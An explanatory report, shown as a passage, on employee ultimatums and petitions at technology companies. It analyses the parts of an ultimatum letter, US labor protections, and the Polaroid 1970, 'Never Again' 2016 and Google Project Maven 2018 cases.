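# Conditions stated in past employee ultimatums at AI and technology companies

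## What an employee ultimatum contains

An employee ultimatum is a letter in which employees make a demand and say they will resign, strike, or go to the press if management refuses. It usually includes a deadline. The best-known example is the OpenAI letter of November 2023, in which most of the company's staff told the board to resign or they might leave for Microsoft. Groups of employees at technology companies have written to management since 1970 about work they want the company to stop or never begin. Many of these letters concern military, police or foreign-government customers, and many contain no threat.

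Disputes over whether a company conceded tend to depend on the wording of the letter, so this section describes the parts of an ultimatum letter before the report examines real ones.

### The six parts of a letter

Suppose that engineers at Northlight, an invented company that makes image-recognition software, send this to their chief executive:

> We ask Northlight to cancel Project Heron, its contract to supply software to the border police. We also ask it to publish a list of its government customers. If the Heron contract is still in force at noon on 1 March, we will resign. Ana Ruiz, our elected staff representative, will read the contract register that day and tell us whether the contract is still in force. Signed, 212 of Northlight's 300 engineers.

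| Part | Meaning | In the Northlight letter |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | What the staff ask the company to do or to stop doing | Cancel Heron; publish the customer list |
| Trigger | The event or failure to act that brings the threatened consequence into effect | The Heron contract is still in force |
| Stated consequence | What the signatories say they will do if the trigger occurs | Resign |
| Deadline | The time by which the company must act | Noon on 1 March |
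| Signatories | The people who put their names to the letter | 212 of 300 engineers |
| Judge of compliance | Whoever decides whether the company has met the demand or crossed the line | Ana Ruiz, using the contract register |

The trigger often looks like the demand in negative form, but here it covers only part of the demand. The engineers ask for two things but threaten to leave over only one, so Northlight could cancel Heron without publishing anything and still not lose anyone.

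Without the stated consequence, an ultimatum is a request that the chief executive can decline without any named penalty. Without the trigger ("We ask Northlight to cancel Heron. We will resign."), it is unclear whether the engineers will leave over a refusal, a delay, or the missing customer list, and they may not agree among themselves.

Without the deadline, Northlight never has to refuse the employees' demand, because it can open a review of the contract and leave it open indefinitely.

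The number of signatories and their jobs both matter. A company can replace a dozen engineers, but it may not be able to ship its product if it loses 212 of its 300. Without the names, the chief executive cannot tell which loss is being threatened. Some organizers withhold the names because the company could use them to decide whom to dismiss. The threat's credibility depends partly on the signatories' outside options, meaning what they can fall back on if they leave, such as a job offer elsewhere.

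The demand is the easiest part of this letter to omit. Without it, management could still tell what to do about Heron from the sentence "If the Heron contract is still in force at noon on 1 March, we will resign", and only the customer list would be lost.

If an ultimatum names nobody to judge compliance, the harm comes late, when the company says it has complied. For example, Northlight might move Heron to a subsidiary on 27 February and announce that it has cancelled the contract. If Ruiz reads the register, the engineers will know by the afternoon of 1 March whether the company has complied. Without someone in that role, the company judges its own compliance, and 212 people must each decide whether to believe it when believing it means keeping their jobs.

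### Petitions, pledges and kinds of condition

A demand that states no consequence for refusal is a petition, and it doesn't commit the signatories to any action. It can still work if management is embarrassed or fears that employees will quietly leave.

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if a stated condition is met. For example, a Northlight engineer might pledge, "I will resign on 1 March if at least 150 of my colleagues make the same promise." This eases the fear of resigning alone, because nobody is bound until enough colleagues have joined. The pledge is aimed at other engineers and need not include a demand on the company. Organizers can also use conditional pledges to build an ultimatum, collecting them privately and sending the letter only when they have the required number. Other conditional pledges don't depend on how many people sign. "I will refuse if my manager assigns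 me to Heron" binds each signer individually.

What staff ask for comes in three kinds, which behave differently once the company has replied:

- A **named-project condition** is about one identified contract or product: "Cancel Project Heron."
- A **category condition** is about a class of work: "Build no surveillance technology."
- A **process condition** is about how the company makes decisions: "Give staff a seat on the committee that approves government contracts."

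Anyone who can see the contract register can check the condition about Heron, but that condition wouldn't cover a successor contract under another name. The ban on surveillance technology would, though people could disagree about whether it also covers something like a face-recognition lock on a ministry's front door. Whoever settles such disagreements has much of the power, so a condition that bans a category needs a judge of compliance more than one that names a project does. The committee seat is easy to verify, but Northlight could grant it in full, then outvote the new member and renew Heron.

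It also matters whether the ultimatum concerns something the company is already doing. To stop Heron, Northlight has to give up revenue and perhaps pay a penalty to its customer, and everyone can see the change. A company that has no contract with the border police loses no revenue today by promising never to sell to them. But that promise has no natural deadline, because a sale may come up years later, after the signatories have moved on. Someone has to keep checking that the company is honoring the promise, and needs access to the information that would show it.

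### Four outcomes

A demand is *met* when the company does what the staff asked, even if it had other reasons, as Northlight might have had for dropping Heron. It is *partly met* when the company does some of what they asked or a weaker version of it, such as letting the Heron contract run out and not renewing it. It is *refused* when the company says no or lets the deadline pass without answering. It is *met but later reversed* when the company complies but later resumes the same work, as Northlight would if it cancelled Heron in March and signed a similar contract with the border police two years later. Each outcome needs a date because a demand that was met one year may be reversed a few years later.

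### What American law protects

The Northlight engineers are free to resign, but the company could fire them first. Most American employees without a union work "at will," meaning the employer can fire them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, and they can quit just as freely. In *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work*, the legal scholar Crain (2024) notes that companies can therefore discipline or fire workers who protest against the firm's direction, unless a contract explicitly protects them. The constitutional right to free speech does not protect the engineers because it covers public employees who speak on matters of public concern and, as OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech, Part Three* explains, does not apply to the private sector.

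The main exception to at-will dismissal for collective protest is section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It allows employees to engage in "concerted activities for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection", as quoted by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act. According to Crain, the legal test protects employees who act together, or try to, for mutual aid or protection, unless they act illegally or too disloyally.

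Employees do not need a union to be legally protected. NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* traces this rule for strikes to the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), in which workers had walked out of a plant because it was too cold. The justices held that the workers kept their protection even though they had made no specific demand, so a walkout can be lawful without the first of the six parts. Section 7 also covers letters. NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes a case in which staff at an urgent care center wrote anonymously to the owner, asking the owner to reconsider a 10% wage cut. Within a month, the owner had fired two employees who wrote and edited the letter. The Board ordered full back pay and offers of reinstatement.

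Those employees were complaining about their own pay and cold workplace. A letter about Project Heron concerns a customer, and section 7 mostly doesn't protect that kind of complaint. Crain collects the precedents. Nurses who complain for the sake of their patients are not protected, because the word "mutual" in the section refers to employees. A dance teacher who told colleagues that a program did not suit the Hispanic community it served was not protected either; the Board called the criticism admirable but considered it to be about the employer's product. In 2012 a federal appeals court also denied protection to newspaper reporters who held rallies and appealed to readers in a campaign against their publisher's interference in the news. These rulings rest on the view that management decides what a business makes and for whom.

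Employees can also lose legal protection if they publicly disparage their employer's products without tying the complaint to a labor controversy, according to NLRB guidance quoted in Bricker Graydon's *Be Wary of Concerted Protected Activity*. This rule follows a 1953 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programs without mentioning any labor dispute.

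The link to working conditions can be fairly indirect, though. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a union newsletter on minimum-wage and right-to-work laws because both could affect workers' bargaining position, but it warned that at some point the connection becomes too weak. NLRB lawyers also sided with two technology workers fired by Amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* reports that the company fired them 90 minutes after their climate group invited colleagues to a meeting about warehouse workers' concerns. The warehouse workers were fellow employees, unlike a foreign population affected by a company's software.

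How closely advocacy must relate to work to be legally protected has shifted with the leadership of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). Law360's *NLRB Memo Signals Expansion Of Workers' Protected Activity* reported that in March 2021 the agency's acting general counsel, Peter Ohr, told regional offices that advocacy could count as mutual aid even when employees had not explicitly connected it to workplace concerns. The NLRB's *Board Rules Employee’s “Black Lives Matter” Action at Home Depot Was Protected* announced a 2024 ruling that Home Depot broke the law by discharging an employee who refused to remove the letters "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron. The Board saw the lettering as growing out of earlier group complaints about racial discrimination at that store, and held that one workplace objective is enough even if other aims matter more.

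In early 2025 William Cowen, the acting general counsel, rescinded the 2021 memo, which Holland & Knight (2025) described as a halt to the expansion of protected conduct. In November 2025 an appeals court vacated the *Home Depot* ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sides With Home Depot Over NLRB in BLM Dispute* (2025) reports that the court did so because the Board had wrongly evaluated the company's reasons for banning political slogans on uniforms, so the Board's broad reading of "mutual aid" remained in place.

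The ruling closest to the letters in question came on 10 July 2026. Microsoft had fired two employees who organized an on-campus protest against its business with the Israeli government and ignored requests to move it off the property. In NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), the agency's lawyers concluded that section 7 did not cover the protest and that the firings were lawful. The protest aimed to make Microsoft end that business, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and raise money for relief, none of which would improve the employees' lot as employees. The lawyers also rejected the argument that the contracts could reduce employees' pay by damaging Microsoft's reputation and therefore its finances. Accepting that argument would make nearly any business decision a working condition.

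Adding a workplace demand may not be enough to protect organizers. The Microsoft campaign's petition included one, on the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff and their allies, but it did not gain the protest legal protection. The protest invitation led to the months-old petition only through an intermediate link. Microsoft had not punished anyone for the petition itself, so the lawyers did not have to decide whether section 7 covered it. *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), by employer-side lawyers at Labor Relations Update, concludes that a workplace demand must be a genuine objective of the protest, not an afterthought. A letter that included such a demand in its own text would have a better case under *Home Depot*, but would still face the appeals court's warning, in the newspaper case, against wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one.

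Advice of this kind does not bind the Board, as Decker (2026) points out, but it shows how the general counsel will approach similar cases. Three weeks later, the Board itself decided *Whole Foods Market, Inc* (NLRB, 2026). All three members who sat, one of them a Democrat, agreed that workers who wore "Black Lives Matter" messages were not protected, because the display had no goal related to their working conditions. They applied *Home Depot* as existing law, which suggests that even this more generous precedent would give little protection to a letter purely about a customer.

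The precedent may not last. The current general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the Board to overturn it. By custom that takes three votes, and three of the four members since August are Republicans, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) reported in September that the new majority had reversed a 2023 decision on misconduct during protected activity. In McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, the labor lawyer Hugh Murray says a board under another administration could read the Act more broadly again. British staff can separately seek legal recognition of a union, which matters for the Google DeepMind case of 2026.

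Crain argues that the American rule should change because companies recruit on their missions and some people accept lower pay for work they believe in. On this view, the mission is in effect part of their compensation, so employees who protest when the company abandons it are defending their own terms of employment. Employers would answer that choosing customers is central to running a business, and current precedents support them.

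Employees can win a strike even if the law does not protect it. In 2020, employees of the publisher Hachette walked out over its plan to publish Woody Allen's memoir. OnLabor's *The Power of Collective Action* reports that Hachette gave in before the writer could finish working out whether the law covered the strike.

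## Two forerunners: Polaroid in 1970 and the "Never Again" pledge of 2016

### Polaroid and the passbooks

In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a research scientist at the instant-camera maker Polaroid, and her colleague Ken Williams noticed an identity card on a bulletin board at the company's headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Hunter, quoted in Boston Art Review, the card showed a man from Williams's photographic group alongside an African name and the words "Department of South Africa". African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* recounts that the two then discovered that the South African government was using Polaroid products to make passbook photographs.

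Under apartheid, every Black South African had to carry a passbook at all times and hand it over to any white policeman who asked. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported that the 20-page book recorded the holder's tax payments and residence permits, and that an employer had to sign it every month. The government used passbooks to control where Black people lived and when they could move about.

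The extent of Polaroid's involvement is still partly unsettled. Its ID-2 system, on sale since 1966, photographed a person and a sheet of personal details and sealed both into one plastic card. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers*, written in support of the campaign, claimed that the government was producing its 15 million passbooks with the ID-2. The historian Jelonnek (2019), in *Polaroid in Südafrika*, found no proof of this and no passbook in the ID-2's format. Ten employees who defended the company in 1971 counted 65 systems sold in South Africa, 52 to private firms and 13 to the military. They also conceded that 10% of passbook photographs were on Polaroid film, taken with other cameras. The Crimson, citing the company's own statistics, reported that 20% were taken with Polaroid equipment in 1970. So the campaigners probably overstated the role of the ID-2, but they had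 good reason to complain about the film.

The protest began small. Time's *Polaroid's Big Gamble on Small Cameras* counted a dozen employees who put up posters inside the company in October 1970. They called themselves the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, and more than 200 people, most of them workers according to Unger (1970), in *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy*, came to their first rally, on 7 or 8 October. Contreas (1971), in *Actions at Polaroid*, lists three demands:

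1. Polaroid should announce a policy of complete disengagement from South Africa.
2. It should announce its position in the United States and South Africa at the same time.
3. It should give the profits it had earned in South Africa to the recognized African liberation groups.

The movement threatened a boycott, which customers would have to carry out. That made sense for a dozen people in a company of several thousand, because their resignations would have harmed it little. Dissent's *When Polaroid Workers Fought Apartheid* calls it the first anti-apartheid boycott of an American corporation. The organizers were less clear about what would end it. In a letter of 2 November, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement dated the boycott call to 27 October and said the boycott would last until Polaroid stopped all sales in South Africa, which was only the first of the three demands. Contreas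 wrote that it would last until the company met all three.

Polaroid refused to meet the group. Arthur Barnes, a vice president, said the company did not deal with "demands from the street". Edwin Land, the founder, argued that if Polaroid ended its South African business, newspapers would inflate "two or three people" into a vast movement, which would soon return with new demands. Any employer facing an ultimatum can make Land's argument, and it has some force when the demands are open-ended. The group's first demand was not open-ended, because Polaroid could meet it in full by leaving South Africa.

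Even so, Polaroid made a partial concession before the date the movement gave for its boycott call. In a memo of 6 October, it had denied any sign that the government was using the ID-2 in its apartheid program. On 21 October it told staff that it was ending sales of any product, including film, that might go into the passbooks, and The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970) reported the halt two days later. Contreas calls the two memos contradictory. That seems too strong, because the denial concerned only the ID-2, but the company had certainly changed its position.

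In newspaper advertisements on 25 November, Polaroid said that it abhorred apartheid and answered "We don't know" to the question of whether it would stop doing business in South Africa. It then sent four employees to investigate, none of them from the movement. In mid-January 1971 it announced what it called an experiment. Polaroid would press its South African distributor, the independent company Frank & Hirsch, to raise Black employees' pay and benefits and train more of them. Polaroid would also contribute to Black education. Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?* explains that Polaroid would keep selling to private companies but not to the government.

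The workers' first demand, that Polaroid leave South Africa, was at most partly met, because the company had agreed to drop only one customer. Some Polaroid money did reach liberation groups, though the company had not intended it. Polaroid had given $20,000 to Boston's United Black Appeal, and the foundation that distributed the money gave a share to organizations working for the liberation of Black South Africans, to show support for the workers. Contreas cites a *Boston Globe* report that Polaroid was "shocked".

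By then the organizers were losing their jobs. Polaroid said that Williams had resigned, but Boston Art Review says the company let Williams go. Jelonnek cites a 1971 magazine report that Polaroid forced out two more employees. Hunter still worked there when she testified at the United Nations on 3 February 1971. By late March, according to The Harvard Crimson, Polaroid had fired her for organizing the boycott. American law would probably not have helped her, because a boycott over a foreign government has no more to do with pay and hours than the television technicians' leaflets of 1953 did. The movement faded after the dismissals.

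### The delivery note

Polaroid's ban on government sales depended on Frank & Hirsch, which dealt with the customers. According to Jelonnek, Thomas Wyman, a senior vice president at Polaroid, conceded to a U.S. House committee in 1971 that users of ID-2 systems already in the country could get film indirectly, in which case halting the company's own sales to the government would achieve nothing.

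The evidence was a photocopied delivery note for two kinds of Polaroid film. *Southern Africa* magazine (1978) reports that Indrus Naidoo, then an employee of Frank & Hirsch, had someone copy it. The customer was the Bantu Reference Bureau in Pretoria, which administered the passbooks, and the delivery date was 22 September 1975. The copy is unsigned because it was made before the film went out. It reached the United States in October 1975, but Robert Lenzner of the *Boston Globe* did not publish the story until two years later.

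Polaroid then sent investigators, who confirmed that the distributor had hidden the sales. Frank & Hirsch billed the government through a Johannesburg drugstore and delivered the goods directly to the agencies in unmarked cartons and vehicles. On 21 November 1977 Polaroid cut its business ties with South Africa, becoming the first major American company to leave for political reasons, according to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*. Management denied having known about the breach.

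Polaroid thus did in 1977 more or less what its workers had demanded in 1970, but it left because its own 1971 ban on government sales had been breached. Other pressures had also built up. *Southern Africa* credits churches and community groups alongside the company's Black workers, and Polaroid's investigators arrived shortly after the death of the activist Steve Biko, when the government had just banned the association through which Polaroid funded Black education. Leaving also cost Polaroid little, since its sales in the country came to less than $5 million a year. The departure was not quite complete, because Polaroid did not tell its distributors elsewhere to stop supplying South Africa.

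The company's narrower commitment was also much harder to verify than the workers' demand. If Polaroid had promised to leave altogether, a box of its film in a Johannesburg shop would have been reason enough to ask questions. Verifying a promise to sell to everyone except the government required the distributor's paperwork, which neither Hunter nor Williams could have seen even if they had kept their jobs. Polaroid's workers had no equivalent of Northlight's Ana Ruiz until Naidoo, who worked for a different company on another continent, took on the role.

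Despite this, the experiment had a long influence. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the episode, traces its influence on student campaigns for divestment and on the Sullivan Principles of 1977, a code that urged American companies to treat their South African workers as they would workers at home. It also concludes that engagement proved futile against apartheid.

### A promise across the industry

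The "Never Again" pledge of December 2016 contained no demands on employers. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had proposed a registry of Muslims and mass deportations. Mic's *Tech workers vow not to build Muslim registry* traces the pledge to a news report that, of nine technology companies, only Twitter had publicly refused to help with a registry. Leigh Honeywell, a security manager at the messaging company Slack, drafted the text with other organizers after a meeting of technology workers. They released it on 13 December, the day before technology executives met Trump.

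In a passage quoted by Fortune (2016), the signers "refuse to build a database of people based on their Constitutionally-protected religious beliefs". The title and preamble recall IBM's part in keeping records for the Holocaust. The commitments then run from ordinary office work to giving up a job:

1. Signers refuse to help create databases with which the U.S. government would "target individuals based on race, religion, or national origin".
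2. Within their organizations, they argue for collecting and keeping less sensitive data, destroying high-risk datasets responsibly, encrypting more, and insisting on proper legal process when the government asks for user data.
3. If they discover misuse of data that they consider illegal or unethical, they work with colleagues and leaders to correct it.
4. If they cannot stop it, they speak out publicly and blow the whistle, without endangering users.
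5. Those with the authority to do so use every available legal defense to stop it.
6. Those without that authority, if their organization forces them to take part, will "resign from our positions rather than comply".

Finally, signers commit to raising questions about the use of data beyond their own companies. The sixth step is a conditional pledge with a narrow trigger. An engineer whose colleagues were building the registry would have to object, and perhaps go to the press, but would not have to resign until the company forced that engineer to join in. The condition is also a category condition, and each signer decides what counts as "unethical". The preamble rejects helping with mass deportations, but the numbered commitments above never mention them, so two honest signers could disagree about whether the condition covers selling ordinary software to an immigration agency.

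In neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers*, the organizers contrast their "specific, action-oriented pledge" with a vague petition and argue that people are more likely to act on a private decision after announcing it. They checked signatures by hand and warned that people could lose their jobs for signing. They expected peers to enforce the pledge, and a companion site, *Accountability guides*, helped signers plan how to hold themselves and their organizations to it.

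The American Civil Liberties Union counts about 60 signatures on the day the pledge was released. Over 2,500 people had signed within a week. The organizers then stopped publishing names because verification was wearing out the volunteers, as they explain in neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here*. Fast Company's *Tech Workers Revolt* (2018) gives the final total as 2,843, including staff of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

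The Outline's *Reasons to be skeptical of Silicon Valley's "Never Again" pledge* questioned the pledge at the time because most signers were rank-and-file employees, and a pledge aimed at companies might have worked better. Apple, Google and Uber said within days that they would not help build a registry, according to the ACLU. The timing suggests that the pledge contributed, but reporters were already asking these companies the same question, so the pledge's influence is hard to separate from that of the press.

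No signer appears to have publicly invoked the pledge when resigning. The registry was never created during Trump's first term, so the clearest trigger never occurred. The nearest cases came later and have no known link to the pledge. In 2019 Sophie Haskins, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitHub, resigned over its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and told Vice why. In February 2025 more than 20 government technologists resigned together rather than do work for Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive, as Fortune (2025) reported. The pledge may still have had unrecorded effects, since an engineer who quietly talked a manager out of storing users' religion would have kept the promise without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

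### One employer or many

The Polaroid workers put a question to one company, which had to answer, even if evasively, and people could check that answer later. No employer had to accept or reject the "Never Again" pledge, so it left no similar record, and nobody can say in what year it was met or refused.

The pledge was safer for its signers than the Polaroid protest. Polaroid knew who its critics were and could dismiss the leaders within months, whereas the pledge's 2,843 signers worked for many employers, so no single company could dismiss them all. But this also weakened the threat to resign, since a company with a few dozen signers among tens of thousands of staff could replace them. Putting one's name to a demand on an employer can also feel more dangerous than making a personal promise. When more than 450 technology workers signed a letter in 2026 asking chief executives to cancel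 ICE contracts, only about 270 gave their names, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs*. The letter's organizer, Anne Diemer, attributed this to fear of layoffs, so a harsher job market may explain much of the difference from 2016.

A campaign could also have one target and thousands of signers. The first large case in AI was the 2018 campaign against Google's Project Maven, for which The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift* reports more than 4,000 signatures from Google workers.

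## Google's Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone video. Surveillance drones were recording more footage than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered a new team to automate part of the analysts' job, starting with footage from the campaign against the Islamic State (Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, 26 April 2017).

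Project Maven used computer vision. People labeled objects in stored footage, engineers trained algorithms on the labels, and the software then flagged similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check. The software initially covered 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He said AI would not be "selecting a target" any time soon, but that the software would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", so his remarks could support either side of the later argument.

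Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) show that the terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google's cloud computing division, warned colleagues that the subject was "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, of the defense sales team, expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google release it first.

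Many Google employees learned of Project Maven in late February 2018, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made the project public on 6 March.

### The letter to Sundar Pichai

By early April, a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was circulating among staff. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints it in full. The signers begin by saying they believe Google "should not be in the business of war" and end with two numbered requests.

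The first, "Cancel this project immediately," is a named-project condition and leaves little to interpret. The word "immediately" rules out letting the contract run to its end.

The second request is a category condition. It asks Google to "draft, publicize and enforce" a clear policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Anyone can check whether Google has published a policy, but only people inside the company can see whether it enforces one. "Its contractors" covers firms that Google hires, but probably not firms that buy from Google. "Ever" is meant to bind future managers. "Build" may not cover renting computers to someone else who builds warfare technology.

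The signers did not define "warfare technology", but the rest of the letter partly indicates what they meant. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had assured staff that Maven's technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it. They also called it unacceptable to help the government with "military surveillance", so they clearly meant more than weapons, but how much more is uncertain. Gizmodo (2018) summarized the request as a policy against any future military work, which would include a payroll system for the navy, but the letter does not explicitly go that far.

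The staff stated no consequence, set no deadline and named no judge of compliance, so the letter is a petition rather than an ultimatum. The nearest thing to a threat is a prediction that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", which describes how customers and job applicants might react but commits no signer to anything. By asking Google to enforce its own policy, the signers left the company to decide what the policy covered. That same week EFF, a digital-rights group, suggested a remedy when it asked whether AI companies taking military contracts would accept an independent ethics board with the power to veto parts of a program. The staff had not asked for a process condition of this kind.

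### Signatures, resignations and Google's defense

The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when *The New York Times* reported on it on 4 April, in an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *Google employees make stand against US drone programme*. Dozens of the signers were senior engineers. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 signatures by mid-May, and Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000 at the start of June. Google then had more than 70,000 employees, so about 6% had signed.

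About a dozen employees resigned over Maven, which Gizmodo described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to any military work, while others thought that people rather than algorithms should handle potentially lethal tasks. Several complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. Their written accounts of why they left circulated in an internal document. One told Gizmodo that leaving was "the strongest possible statement". The employees had not threatened to resign in the letter, so management had no way of knowing in April how many might leave, or whether cancelling Maven would keep them.

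Academics supported the staff in an open letter hosted by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers worried about autonomous weapons. Lilly Irani, a professor who had once worked at Google, helped write it. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* mentions more than 90 signers at its release. The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) reported nearly 300 on 15 May, and ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* listed 1,179 by 25 June.

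The academics asked for more than the staff had. Besides ending the Maven contract, they wanted Google to keep its users' personal data out of military operations and support a ban on autonomous weapons. They attributed the personal data demand to the staff, but the staff letter doesn't contain it. They also wrote "military technologies", which on most readings is a broader category than the staff's "warfare technology".

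Google defended its part in Maven as small, generic and harmless. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018), a spokesman said that the software was open source and available to any cloud customer, that the models were based only on unclassified data, and that the work was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes". The company said the software flagged images for human review and would save lives. It also claimed that most of the signers had added their names before it had a chance to explain.

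Staff and the public could not verify the "non-offensive" claim. Google declined to release the contract language, and the Pentagon said it could not release it because Google was only a subcontractor. The claim that the software was generic looks weak, because an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept shows Google's team visiting an air force base to meet the analysts who would use the product and considering how to handle their harder cases. This work seems closer to building the "customized AI surveillance engine" described in the staff letter than to providing freely downloadable software.

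At a town hall meeting in April, Greene said Google was drafting ethical principles and promised it would take on no more work like Maven until they were in place, according to Fortune (2018). Greene also apologized for having signed the contract without them.

### Letting the contract lapse

On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the contract. Fortune quotes her announcement that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". The 18-month contract, which began in September 2017, would end in March 2019. An early wire story, *Reports* (2018), gave the end date as the end of 2019, probably in error.

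Greene's explanation suggests that the protest mattered. According to the Gizmodo report excerpted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. The backlash came from the press and academics as well as the staff, and their effects are hard to separate. Losing a dozen people would not by itself have hampered a company of 70,000, but Google was competing hard for a small pool of AI researchers and had reason to worry about its reputation among them.

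It is unclear how much money Google gave up. Greene had told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, Black put Google's share of the $25–30 million deal at $15 million over 18 months. Black also wrote that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept reads this as Google's expected revenue, but it could equally be the Pentagon's budget for the whole program, only part of which would have gone to Google. Either way, the contract was a route to larger ones, and the $9 million figure made it look less important than Google's sales team thought.

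Google therefore partly met the first demand, but refused outright to cancel the project immediately. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, published on 7 June 2018, Greene, the head of Google Cloud, acknowledged the calls to cancel and replied that "Google Cloud honors its contracts". Work on Maven could continue for another nine months.

Some of the Maven work continued on Google's computers after that. In an email that leaked at the start of March 2019, Kent Walker, a senior vice president, wrote that another technology company was taking over and would run some of the workloads on Google's standard cloud service. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reports that Walker distinguished this "basic compute service" from Google's AI products and said that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. Polaroid's film had similarly reached the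 South African government through a distributor, but Polaroid's managers said they had not known, while Google's managers knew about the new arrangement. The staff letter did not clearly forbid it, because the new vendor was Google's customer, not its contractor, and Google could say that it was no longer building anything.

### "Warfare technology" and "principal purpose"

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after the Maven announcement. They list seven general objectives, such as being socially beneficial, and four kinds of AI application that the company would not pursue. The table shows the policy that staff had requested alongside the text in Google's announcement.

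| What staff asked for | What Google wrote | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "neither Google nor its contractors" | "we" | Google makes no promise about its contractors |
| "ever" | "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time" | Google can revise the policy |
| "build" | "design or deploy" | Google's wording is wider, since it covers running a system that someone else built |
| "technology" | "AI" | Other software and plain computing power fall outside |
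| "warfare" | "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | The purpose of the product matters, and a military customer is acceptable |
| "enforce" | "concrete standards that will actively govern our research" | The text names nobody to enforce them |

The fifth row matters most. Google's ban on "weapons or other technologies" covers only those whose main purpose is to injure people, so a product can help an army fight and still be acceptable. Google also said it would continue to work with the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The policy committed Google to looking for more military customers, although staff had wanted it out of "the business of war".

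The other bans were qualified too. Google ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", whereas the signers had objected to military surveillance as such. It ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but would go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) was published the same day. The word "vague" in that headline is fair, but the staff's own phrase was no more precise, and Google at least attempted a definition.

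Google also partly met the second demand by drafting and publishing a policy with a narrower ban. A later version, Google's *AI Principles*, adds that the list of excluded applications "may evolve". In February 2025, the company removed the bans on weapons and surveillance.

Three examples show how far apart the two wordings are.

If the army wanted logistics software to predict which trucks will need spare parts, Google's wording would allow it, because the purpose is to keep trucks running. The staff's wording is harder to apply. Few people would call a parts forecast "warfare technology", but an army needs trucks to fight, and the same software could schedule deliveries of artillery shells. An employee who took "the business of war" literally would object to both uses.

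The staff's wording must forbid image analysis for targeting, since they gave it as an example. Under Google's wording, whether it is forbidden depends on how one describes the product. The company could say that Maven's principal purpose was to spare analysts tedious work, and that a human reviewed every flagged image, so the software did not "directly" facilitate injury. Opponents could answer, as EFF did in April, that some flagged people and objects would end up as the targets of missile strikes. Google's announcement also lists factors for judging technologies with several uses, including whether the company is supplying general-purpose tools or a custom solution. Google's close work with the analysts would count against it on that factor. Google's wording would surely forbid software designed only to pick out people for a strike. Maven did a mixture of things, and Google never said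 whether its principles would allow a new contract of the same kind. Greene said only that the company would complete the existing one in a way "consistent with our AI principles".

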